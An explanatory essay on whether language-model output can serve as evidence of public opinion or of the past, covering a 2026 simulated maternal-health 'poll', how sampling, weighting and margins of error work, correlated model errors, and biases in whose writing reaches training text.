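# Language-model text as evidence of public opinion and of the past

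## How language models, polls and archives each produce evidence

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue a piece of text. Since that writing includes news, survey reports, letters and works of history, people now ask these programs questions they used to ask pollsters and historians, such as what a population thinks, what happened in a certain year, or how someone long dead would have answered. Silicon sampling means using a model's answers in place of answers from human survey respondents, and a synthetic respondent is one simulated survey-taker. The answers come as fluent prose or tidy percentages, and some readers treat them as findings. A case from the spring of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties with doing so.

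### The maternal-health "poll" of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Bentonville, Arkansas, launched a campaign to halve US maternal mortality within five years and published what it called a poll. "Americans are united on maternal health," Heartland Forward (2026) wrote at the top of the press release. The summary sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), reported that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and 43.6% know that the US rate is higher than in peer nations. It also reported that 78.8% support more federal funding and 79.2% support paid maternity leave, and that 51.1% of Black respondents were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8% of White respondents.

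Heartland Forward had commissioned the work from Aaru, a start-up that uses language models to simulate survey-takers, so there were no human respondents. The group disclosed this near the end of the release, where it described a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". That phrase is accurate about the simulation but wrong about the adults, since none were surveyed. On the summary sheet, the group explained that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", called the company's data exceptionally accurate, and claimed that the approach avoids bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. The claim about fatigue is true because programs don't tire, but the group offered no evidence on bias. It also did not give the exact number of simulated respondents, the wording of the questions or a margin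 of error.

According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents "report that they or someone close to them" had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The press release described them as nearly 60% of Americans. This figure is a count of things that happened to people, and a synthetic respondent has never been pregnant and has no family or friends. It is easier to imagine a model inferring how people would probably answer an opinion question.

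The news outlet Axios covered the campaign the same day. In its morning newsletter, Axios (2026) reported that new findings by Aaru showed that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", without mentioning simulation. The web version, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), now describes Aaru as an AI simulation research firm, and an editor's note records the change. Neither version gave the percentages, which were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. Those figures were for trusted messengers on maternal health, which is not quite the same as trusting one's own doctor. On 31 March, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported the 88% figure and credited it to the nonprofit, again without mentioning Aaru or simulation.

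Weatherby and Recht write in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the findings "were made up". Whether such a product should be called a "poll" is a separate dispute. But "made up" doesn't explain why the software produced 88% and not 40%, which depends on how these models work.

### How a language model produces an answer

To train a language model, software first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model is very good at continuing almost any kind of text. Given the words "Most Americans think that maternal mortality is", it assigns high probability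 to whatever tends to follow such words in its training text. If that text happens to reflect how opinion divides in the country, the continuation may too, but training improves the prediction of the next token and does not involve comparing it with a count of people's opinions.

A model trained only to predict text may well answer a question with more questions. To make it a better assistant, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This post-training changes the probabilities again, making some ways of answering more likely.

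To write a reply, the model computes a score for each possible next token, the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the draws on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads them out. Temperature can therefore change the result when researchers tally the draws as a measure of public opinion. Suppose that a model answers a survey question with a single word, and that "yes" scores one unit higher than "no". At a temperature of 1, the model answers yes 73% of the time. With the same model, the figure is 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

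In practice, a silicon sample is more varied than a thousand repeats of one question. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter on polls and forecasts, describes the simplest version. The operator gives the model a persona, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah with an income of $70,000, asks it to answer as that person, and repeats this a few thousand times with other personas. Companies add to this method. Aaru, for example, gives each simulated person the sort of news that person would be likely to read. The personas make the answers differ for reasons other than chance, though the temperature still affects every answer.

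The news diet is meant to address the problem that training text stops at some date while opinion keeps changing. Many models can also search the web, using software that fetches pages and adds them to the text the model is continuing. Writers at Harvard's Ash Center argue that AI agents can in this way take in new information before they answer, from the same news and social media that people of the matching demographic see. A model with a search tool can retrieve reports of a hospital closure last Tuesday, but it still has to predict how people in the town feel about it, unless somebody has already asked them and published the answers.

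### How a probability poll works

A pollster cannot ask 260 million adults what they think, so a poll depends heavily on how its respondents are chosen. A probability poll selects people at random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, defines this as selection "with a known non-zero probability from a known frame", where the frame is the list from which the pollster draws (AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026)). Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that Pew picks home addresses at random from a giant US list and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in poll, people sign themselves up, often for a reward, and the pollster does not know what chance any given person had of being included.

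Not everyone who gets a letter replies, and the people who do reply differ from those who don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. Suppose graduates make up 50% of those who answered but 35% of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 60% of graduates and 40% of the others favour some policy, the raw result is 50% and the weighted one is 47%. Real polls weight on many traits at once. For its June tracking poll, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) weighted on population density, internet use and recalled 2024 vote, among other things, and also corrected for unequal chances of selection.

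Random selection is what makes it possible to work out how far chance alone could have thrown the result off. Let $p$ be the true share of the population that would say yes, and $n$ the number of people interviewed. If the pollster could repeat the random draw over and over, the results would scatter around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors. The scatter is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters use $p = 0.5$. For 1,000 respondents:

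$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} = 1.96 \times 0.0158 \approx 0.031$$

This is the margin of error of plus or minus 3 points. The size of the country barely affects it, and a pollster needs four times as many interviews to halve it. Weighting widens the margin slightly, because a sample that counts some people more than others carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Pollsters call this the design effect. In the example with graduates, 1,000 weighted interviews are as informative as about 917 unweighted ones, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.2 points. Margins are much wider for subgroups. In its March poll of 1,343 people, KFF (2026) gave a margin of 3 points for the whole sample and 6 points for the 449 Democrats in it.

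If Heartland Forward's 52.6% had come from 1,000 randomly chosen people, the same calculation would give an interval from 49.5% to 55.7%, and a careful reporter would have hesitated over the word "majority". But it came from a simulation, and an interval computed from a thousand draws from a model only describes how far those draws might stray from the model's own long-run average. With enough draws, the interval shrinks to almost nothing, even if the model is wrong about the public. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from a site that averages polls, argues that whether there are 500 synthetic respondents or 50,000, they are all draws from the same model and add no new information about the public. The same applies to the "targeted oversamples in nine Southern states" in Heartland Forward's release. Interviewing extra people in Arkansas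 improves a pollster's estimate for the state, but simulating extra Arkansans only gives a more precise measure of what the model already predicts there.

Real polls can still be wrong by much more than their margin of error, which covers only the chance variation between random samples. It leaves out errors from badly worded questions, people who never reply and wrong guesses about who will vote. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, gives two examples from primaries held on the same night in August 2026. In Wisconsin, the final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, and she lost by about 1. In Minnesota, a final poll had Peggy Flanagan 2 points behind, and she won by 19.6. The margin of error on a lead is about double the margin on a single share, but even then, sampling error in a poll of ordinary size is far smaller than 20 points. Kennedy likewise warns that some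 recent election polls with probability samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

A real poll lets readers look for the fault, because there were interviews and the pollster can describe them. On the day of the Walton story, Axios' health page (Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026)) also carried an Axios-Ipsos poll, with a short note describing a probability sample of 1,225 adults, interviewed on 6–9 March, and a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ipsos (2026) published the wording of its questions and the share of people who skipped them. It also noted that a question on insurance costs had asked about "next year" in October and "this year" in March. Heartland Forward's later work was closer to this kind of polling. In July its maternal-health campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, and 77% said that maternal health in America needed to improve,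 as Axios reported in *Poll* (2026). The survey's questions and population differ from Aaru's, so the 77% neither confirms nor refutes the 88%.

### How historians treat a source

Historians cannot draw a random sample of people from the past, so they work with what somebody wrote down and somebody else kept. Their methods mostly involve asking how a document came to exist.

A primary source comes from the time and the people under study. A burial register that a parish clerk filled in during an epidemic is a primary source on the deaths, while a history that a scholar wrote from such registers two centuries later is a secondary source. The same document can be either, depending on the question. A school textbook from the 1950s is a secondary source on the French Revolution but a primary source on what children learned in the 1950s. A primary source can also be wrong, because the clerk may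 have guessed or left out the paupers.

Provenance is the record of who made a document or claim, when, and how it reached us. Historians use it to judge what the writer could have known and what reasons the writer had to slant it, and to detect forgeries and altered copies. Corroboration is the search for other sources that agree. These sources must be independent, since ten newspapers that reprinted one telegram count as one source.

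These habits work well on the 88% figure. It appears in the press release, the summary sheet, the Axios story of 31 March and FiftyPlusOne's blog post, but in all four it comes from a single run of Aaru's software, so their only source for what Americans think about maternal mortality is a model. The documents are still good primary sources on some other questions. The release is excellent evidence of what Heartland Forward wanted people to believe in March 2026, and the newsletter shows what Axios first told its readers, which the amended web page now shows only through the editor's note.

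A language model's statement about the past usually can't be traced to its sources. Training uses millions of documents to adjust one shared set of numbers, and the model keeps no record of which documents lie behind a given sentence. If it gives a year for an epidemic, the year may come from a register, a novel or a mistake on a website, and the reader can't tell which. A web search partly solves this by providing a page the reader can check, but then the page is the evidence and the model has served as a finding aid.

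A generated sentence is always a primary source on the model that produced it. It is evidence about a public or a past only if the people in question, or reliable witnesses to them, left words that reached the training text, training preserved the differences between those people, and the prompt brings out the right differences. For living people, opinion must also not have changed since the training text was written. The output can be equally fluent when any of these conditions fails, so we need to ask what, if anything, a generated sentence adds to what we already know about a public or a past.

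## Measuring opinion versus predicting it

A reader who sees that 88% of simulated Americans call maternal mortality a serious problem, and concludes that about 88% of real ones do, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The training text records what the population thinks.
2. The model preserves the spread of those views, including the unpopular ones.
3. A persona picks out the part of that spread that belongs to the group it describes.
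4. The match also holds for new questions and for dates after the training text ends.

If all four premises are true, the output shows what the public thinks. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be 41% sure of all four. The output can still be right when a premise fails, because errors sometimes cancel, but that gives no reason to trust the next output.

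The training text may include people's own statements of their views and journalists' reports of survey results. A model that gives an accurate figure for presidential approval could be drawing on either. If it relies on published surveys, its figure is in effect a summary of polls that other people have already conducted.

The premises about spread and personas are easier to test, because a researcher can build a persona from a real person and compare the answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, did this for 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, which draws probability samples in 28 countries. They described each person to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. Among the real people, the details in the personas accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. In the models' answers, the persona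 produced 3.2 times as much variation for Gemini and 2.4 times as much for GPT-5-mini. Asking the model again recovered little of the variation among real people that the personas could not predict.

The synthetic answers were closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for a profile, but they correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.26) with the answers of the real person each persona was based on. Suchecki and Florès therefore compare the model to a judge working from a few cues rather than to a person drawn at random from a group. Answers produced this way can get a group's average roughly right while hiding how much its members disagree. In an extreme case, if 60% of a group favours a policy and the model gives every persona the likeliest answer, support in the simulated group is 100%.

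A persona may also contain too little information to predict a person's answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees to test how well eleven facts about a person, such as age, job and sector, predict that person's answers. A statistical model fitted to real respondents did only 1.0% better with these facts than a forecast based only on other people's answers, so a language model given the same profile has little useful information.

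Predicting answers to new questions or at later dates is a different problem. In a comment in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, Nate Silver gives the example of a young Black man who voted for Trump, a kind of voter pollsters struggle to reach. A model might estimate his views reasonably well from past patterns, but Silver argues that it would not detect the shift if voters like him then changed their minds.

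### What makes a result a measurement

Even an exactly correct simulated figure is produced differently from a poll result. A poll result depends on what people think at the time. If 5% of adults stopped supporting a policy last night, a random-sample poll this week will tend to show support 5 points lower, even if the pollster doesn't know that anything happened. A simulation will show the drop only if its inputs contain evidence of it and the model correctly predicts the drop from that evidence.

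Tewari, in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, compares a survey to a thermometer and remarks that nobody would trust a thermometer that consulted an AI model to estimate their temperature. An ordinary thermometer also involves some inference, since somebody had to work out which height of the mercury corresponds to which temperature, but the patient's fever is what pushes the mercury up. Some simulations are closer to measurement than others because current opinion has more effect on their results. The Ash Center writers liken questioning a chatbot to analysing social media, and the results of a simulation that takes in this morning's posts do depend partly on what people now think. But the people who posted selected themselves, so the simulation shares the main weakness of an opt-in poll.

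When statisticians fill gaps in data, they draw a related distinction between producing plausible values and supporting valid inference. If some people skip a question about income, an analyst can enter the average for people of the same age and occupation. Each entry is plausible, but the completed data set has too few rich and poor people, and any conclusion about inequality will be wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) applies this distinction to researchers who use a model to extend a panel of real respondents. The answers that Suchecki and Florès collected have much the same fault as the filled-in incomes.

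### Morris's argument against synthetic polls

G. Elliott Morris argues against synthetic polls in the FiftyPlusOne policy statement. He says the purpose of polling is to give voters a way to speak, which pollsters do by interviewing people chosen to represent a population. A simulation uses demographic profiles, earlier surveys and other text to infer what voters would probably say. Morris grants that the inference may come close to observed opinion and that simulations could become very accurate, perhaps soon. He still wouldn't call them polls, because they involve no interviews.

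The rest of Morris's argument is statistical. Polling averages work because each poll adds answers from new people, with measurable uncertainty, and because pollsters make different choices about sampling, wording and weighting, so their errors partly cancel. Simulated respondents add no new people, so their number is no guide to how much weight the result deserves. Simulations also rely on similar text, similar demographic assumptions and sometimes the same earlier polls, so Morris expects them to make similar errors. Adding them to an average could build a shared bias into it. For these reasons FiftyPlusOne excludes simulations, including hybrids that mix human interviews with model-generated ones.

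The point about sample size is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, and a simulation with a bias of 6 points puts support at 56%. With 50,000 synthetic respondents, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.2 points. The usual 95% interval runs from 55.6% to 56.4%. The result looks extremely precise and is still 6 points wrong. A random sample of about 70 people has a standard error of 6 points, so if everyone in it answered honestly, its typical error would be about the same as that of the 50,000. This comparison flatters the poll, since real polls have biases too.

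An error of this size is realistic. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built their own simulation and compared it with real survey results on 16 questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Adding simulated respondents to an ordinary poll can also create false precision. Silver Bulletin reports that the Public Sentiment Institute, a polling firm, "boosted" an online sample of 373 people with 114 AI agents. Under the standard formula, the margin of error is 5.1 points for 373 respondents and 4.4 for 487, but the 114 agents add no information about what anyone thinks. According to Silver Bulletin, even the co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that sells simulations, doesn't find the approach particularly defensible.

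### Why averaging several models may not help

If models made unrelated mistakes, averaging them would help a great deal. Suppose that $m$ models each have a typical error of $\sigma$, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

If three models each have a typical error of 6 points and their errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), their average has a typical error of 3.5 points. If the correlation is 0.78, the average has a typical error of 5.5 points, and using a hundred such models would only reduce it to 5.3.

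The figure of 0.78 is the middle of the range in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training text and similar post-training and architecture as causes. The correlation may well be lower for survey percentages, because the forecasting questions had yes-or-no outcomes, and when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, given that some questions are harder than others.

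Even so, models share more errors than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, so even as individual models improve, averaging several may not be much more accurate than using one.

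*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared language models' predictions of the candidates' favourability during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. The predictions came from a data set of questions put to the models almost daily. All nine model configurations overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, so averaging them could not have removed the error. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and web access did not consistently help. For Donald Trump the errors were smaller and went in both directions, so averaging could have removed some of them. These were 2024 models answering plain questions, and a purpose-built system might do better.

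Electric Twin averages predictions from different models and prompts. Its co-founder, Ben Warner, showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this replicated survey results more accurately than a recent academic method. That is compatible with Morris's argument, because averaging reduces errors that the predictions don't share. But combining models didn't help when Morris and colleagues tried it. How much averaging helps therefore depends on the models and the question, and an operator can't work it out without some human answers for comparison.

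### The case for simulation

Pollsters rely on models too, and increasingly so as fewer people answer. Morris and colleagues write that roughly 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. At 1%, a pollster needs to contact 100,000 people to get 1,000 interviews, and must assume that, after weighting, the 99,000 who didn't take part think like the 1,000 who did. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025), a study of simulated respondents in Chile, lists other sources of error, including incomplete sampling lists, tired respondents and the wording of questions. It proposes that simulations might complement surveys and partly replace them. On this view, polls and simulations are both models, and people should use whichever is more accurate.

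Silver Bulletin accepts that pollsters' modelling choices can change their results dramatically, but distinguishes adjusting people's answers from predicting them. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else in a sample favour a policy, weighting by education cannot produce a result below 40% or above 60%. Respondents' answers do not limit a simulation in this way. Silver Bulletin also applies its rule to models that do not use AI, excluding from its averages any "polls" made with MRP, a statistical technique that uses survey data to estimate opinion in places where the pollster interviewed few people.

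This is a good reason not to call simulations polls, but a careful simulation could still be more accurate than a poll if the people who answer the poll are unusual in ways that the weights don't correct for.

Aaru goes further, claiming that simulation can be more accurate than asking people, because people are poor guides to their own behaviour. Its main example is a survey by the consulting firm EY of 3,600 affluent investors in more than 30 markets, which took six months. Aaru says it simulated the survey in a day in August 2025, without having seen the results. Of the heirs in EY's survey, 82% said they would keep their parents' financial adviser. Aaru's simulation gave 43%, and the company says that industry studies put the share who really stay at 20–30%. It blames the survey question, because heirs have to imagine a parent's death, perhaps ten or twenty years ahead, and are being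 asked by the industry whose services they would be dropping. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh gives another explanation, "People lie" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*).

People often do fail to act on their stated intentions, but the example has several problems. EY's heirs answered a question about what they would do, and the 82% may be an accurate count of what they intended, or were at least prepared to say. ThinkAdvisor's *81% of Wealth Inheritors Say They'll Fire Their Parents' Advisor* (June 2025) reported almost the reverse of EY's result, so the sample or the wording may matter more than any general tendency to lie. Low figures had also been in print for years. Burroughes (2019), in *Inheritors Highly Likely To Fire Parents' Advisors*, reported that 13% of affluent investors polled by the research firm Cerulli Associates used the same adviser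 as their parents. A model could have picked up such figures from the trade press without any particular insight into heirs.

Aaru also counts both agreement and disagreement with the EY survey as success. Across the 53 questions it compared, its results differed from the survey's by an average of 7.1 percentage points, which it presents as close. Where the results diverged, on inheritance and a few other topics, it says the survey was wrong. Only an outside record of what people did can show which was wrong. Such records exist for purchases and votes, so simulations and surveys can be compared fairly on those, but most opinions can only be checked by asking people.

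The most convincing argument for simulation is that a decent prediction can help with decisions even if it isn't a measurement. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The model was often good at ranking treatments by how well they worked, but its estimates of the effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, with the same accuracy on studies published after GPT-4's training. Suppose one message raises support by 3 points and another by 1, but the model predicts 6 and 2. A campaign could use those predictions to choose the better message, but if it set its budget by the predicted 6 points, it would gain only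 3.

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, which are small moderated discussions with voters. Their rules depend first on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to understand how voters form and justify their views in conversation, they require live groups in every case. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift out of character and underrepresent minority views. If the party wants to compare messages or test its assumptions, simulation can help, and the safeguards depend on the stakes:

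| Use of the result | What Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Prompted personas or simulations built on participant data |
| Limited, fairly reversible decisions | Simulations built on real data, with a round of human calibration where needed |
| Paid advertising, voter targeting | Human calibration as a minimum, and live testing before the party deploys anything |

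They support these rules with earlier research and an invented campaign, but don't test them on a real one. They also warn that because simulation is cheap, a faction within a party could keep commissioning simulations until one gives the result it wants, and strategists who stop running live groups may lose the skill of interpreting them. In his advice to campaigns, Silver similarly argues that when AI makes it cheaper to draw conclusions from data, new data from hard-to-reach voters becomes more valuable, since rival campaigns don't have it.

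### The value of being asked

Some objections to simulating opinion would remain even if the simulations were always accurate. Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center expects that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says asking real people is still a core point of polling. Polls let leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. Morris cites the political scientist Sidney Verba, who used to say that polls give everyone an equal chance to participate, as democracy ideally should. In *AI can't replace polling*, Morris (2025) retells Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" as a warning. In the story, a computer interviews one representative American each year, infers how everyone else would vote and fills every elected office accordingly.

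Unlike an election, though, a poll doesn't decide who governs. An American adult's chance of being in any given 1,000-person poll is about 1 in 260,000, so hardly anybody loses an opportunity to speak when one pollster switches to simulation. It also matters little for democracy if a drinks company simulates its customers. The argument is stronger when officials claim to know what the public wants, because people who are actually asked can reject the question, refuse to answer or say something that nobody expected.

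Interviewing people about a policy can also change what they say about it. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* describes people who sound supportive at first but raise concerns once an interviewer asks them to think further. In dialogues and focus groups, people also explain their reasons and the trade-offs they would accept. A simulation can generate similar text, but the people it simulates haven't thought further about the policy or accepted any trade-off.

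### When published simulations shape opinion

If leaders act on simulated opinion and talk about it in public, they may influence the opinion they think they are reporting. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises this worry in an interview with Karpas in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). Political elites already do much to set what the public thinks about, and she fears that if they learn about the public from AI and repeat it back to the public, the shared reality will have "at its core artificiality". *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

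There is less evidence on how often this happens. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Axios, 2026) describes Median Strategies, an unknown firm that admitted in August 2026 to faking its polls. One of them put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the Wisconsin primary, and political commentators quickly picked it up, reinforcing the consensus that she was the favourite. The firm fabricated the figures outright, so the case shows how easily poll numbers can circulate with no respondents behind them, however they were produced. It doesn't show that the fake poll moved voters, since other polls also had Hong well ahead and she lost.

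Simulations draw on published polls, and Morris worries that if pollsters in turn use simulated data, each will repeat the other's errors. Published support for a policy could then change without any voter changing their mind. Suppose a simulation overstates support by 6 points and a pollster uses its output for a quarter of a sample. Even if the human answers are exactly right, the published figure will be 1.5 points too high, and a later model trained on it will start with that error.

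## Whose words reach the training text

Imagine a country made up of two groups of equal size. In the first, 60% of people support some policy, and in the second 30% do, so 45% of the country supports it. Suppose that people in the first group write four times as much, and that their writing is twice as likely to survive until somebody collects it. The collection then holds eight pages from the first group for every page from the second, or 89% of the text against 11%. Even if every page states its author's honest opinion, support in the text is

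$$\frac{8 \times 60\% + 1 \times 30\%}{9} \approx 57\%$$

A minority view now looks like a majority view, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake. This is one way the first premise, that the training text records what the population thinks, can be false.

A view has to pass through seven steps before a model can learn from it. Someone who holds it must write it down and publish it. Somebody must then preserve the text and, if it is on paper, scan it. A crawler (a program that saves copies of web pages) has to find it, the developer's filters have to keep it, and a licence or the law has to allow its use, unless the developer ignores both. Small differences between groups multiply across these steps. A group with a 20% advantage at each one ends up with about 3.6 times as much text per person as a group without it.

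### Selection bias and survivorship bias

Selection bias is distortion that arises because some people or events are likelier than others to enter the data. Let $\pi_i$ be the amount of text that person $i$ contributes to the collection, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that person supports the policy and 0 otherwise. The gap between support in the text and support in the population is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi, y)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

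which is the covariance between how much people contribute and what they think, divided by the average contribution. In the example, the two groups contribute 8 units and 1 unit per person, so the average is 4.5. The covariance is 0.525, and the gap is 11.7 points. If prolific writers and everyone else held the same views, the covariance would be zero and the text would give the right figure, however odd a group the writers were. So a skew in who writes only distorts the answer to a question on which writers and non-writers differ.

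Survivorship bias is the form of selection bias in which only what lasted can be observed. If Wikipedia neglects some subjects because most of its editors are men, that is selection bias but not survivorship bias, because the missing articles were never written. As an example of survivorship bias, suppose that supporters and opponents of a law published equally many web pages in 2013, the supporters on newspaper sites and the opponents on personal blogs. If 80% of the newspaper pages and 40% of the blog pages still load ten years later, a reader will find two supporting pages for every opposing one. An early copy of the web would correct this error, but it would not supply the missing Wikipedia articles.

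### Who writes and publishes

Training text routinely includes Wikipedia. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the site has more than 600,000 active users, defined as account holders who made an edit in the past 30 days. That is fewer than one person in 10,000 worldwide, and 45% of them contribute to the English edition. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, in which 80% of editors identified as male and 14% as women. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* (2023) adds that Black Americans are 11.6% of the US population but 1.1% of US editors. Wiki Education recruits new editors, which gives it a reason to stress these gaps, but the figures come from the foundation.

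Encyclopedia articles are supposed to summarise published sources rather than their editors' opinions, so the gaps probably affect the choice of subjects more than the balance of views on, say, paid leave. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria, according to Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

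Forums affect training text through what their users recommend as well as what they write. To build the training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues report that, as of 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, while 43% identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. They also found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, an open replica of this collection, supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each. Professional journalists therefore wrote many of these pages, and they are an unusual group too. In 2018, racial minorities were 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Reddit's users may have changed since 2016, and newer models learn from much more than the pages those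 users recommend.

Ordinary websites are a broader source, but most don't belong to individuals. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had made each site. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Even an individual's website may not include their opinions. A plumber's website may be good evidence of what plumbers charge, but it probably doesn't mention the plumber's views on immigration.

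### What survives and what gets scanned

People in the past who could not write appear only in what others wrote about them. Archivists then decided which documents to keep. Gururangan and colleagues cite the historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot on how institutional archives have favoured colonial voices over colonised ones when documenting events. These gaps are easy to miss because readers see only the documents that exist.

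Newspapers are among the richest surviving sources for Victorian Britain, but they had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of people with property. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose news?* that few newspapers addressed the working-class majority. They also measured how the digitised papers differ from those once in print. They compared the British Newspaper Archive, a large online collection, as it stood in 2021, with the papers listed in Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that first appeared in 1846 and recorded each paper's price and declared politics.

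About 20% of British newspaper titles had been digitised by then. For almost the whole period, the share of Liberal papers was about 10 percentage points higher in the digital collection than in the directories. The share of neutral and independent papers was generally about 5 points lower, because early digitisation projects had concentrated on openly political titles. The comparison counts titles, not readers or pages, and the directories are incomplete. Mitchell, for example, left out several suffragette publications that the archive now includes as newspapers.

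Coverage was lower when measured by pages. *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* (2020) estimated that the archive's 37 million pages were about 6% of the total. The archive has since grown to more than 92 million pages, which would be about 15% of the same estimated total.

A researcher who trains a model on old newspapers may have to use a much smaller and more lopsided collection. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (Beelen and van Strien, 2022) used an openly accessible set of about 1.9 billion tokens, 62% of which came from the *Sun*, a London paper that was liberal at the time. The paper acknowledges that the set "massively overrepresents a London, liberal perspective". Beelen and van Strien could at least measure this imbalance, whereas *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) trained models on 47,685 digitised books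 from the British Library and reports that the criteria for choosing those books remain unclear.

After a page is scanned, character-recognition software has to turn the image into text. Silcock and Dell (2023), in *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English*, found that the software got 4.3% of characters wrong in American local newspaper headlines from the 1920s and 1.5% in those from the 1980s. If errors fell independently, a five-letter word would have a 20% chance of containing at least one in the 1920s headlines and a 7% chance in the 1980s headlines. In the British collection, Beelen and colleagues found more errors in cheap papers than in expensive ones, perhaps because of poorer paper and ink. Cheap papers can therefore contribute fewer legible words even when they are in the collection.

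Repetition distorts the record in the opposite direction, by overrepresenting some writers. Around half of the articles in American local papers came from newswires such as the Associated Press. Silcock and Dell's collection contains 34.9 million headlines for about 6 million distinct stories, so each story ran in nearly six papers on average. Developers usually try to remove duplicates from training text, but editors often shortened wire stories heavily, which makes the copies harder to detect. A model trained on these papers could easily learn the Associated Press's account of an event as though hundreds of local papers had reported it independently.

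Writing on the web can also disappear quickly. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. MediaPost's *Info Drain* reports that 8% of pages from 2023 were already inaccessible. ISSN's summary of the Pew study, also titled *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), adds that nearly 20% of tweets vanish within months and that 54% of Wikipedia pages have at least one dead link in their references.

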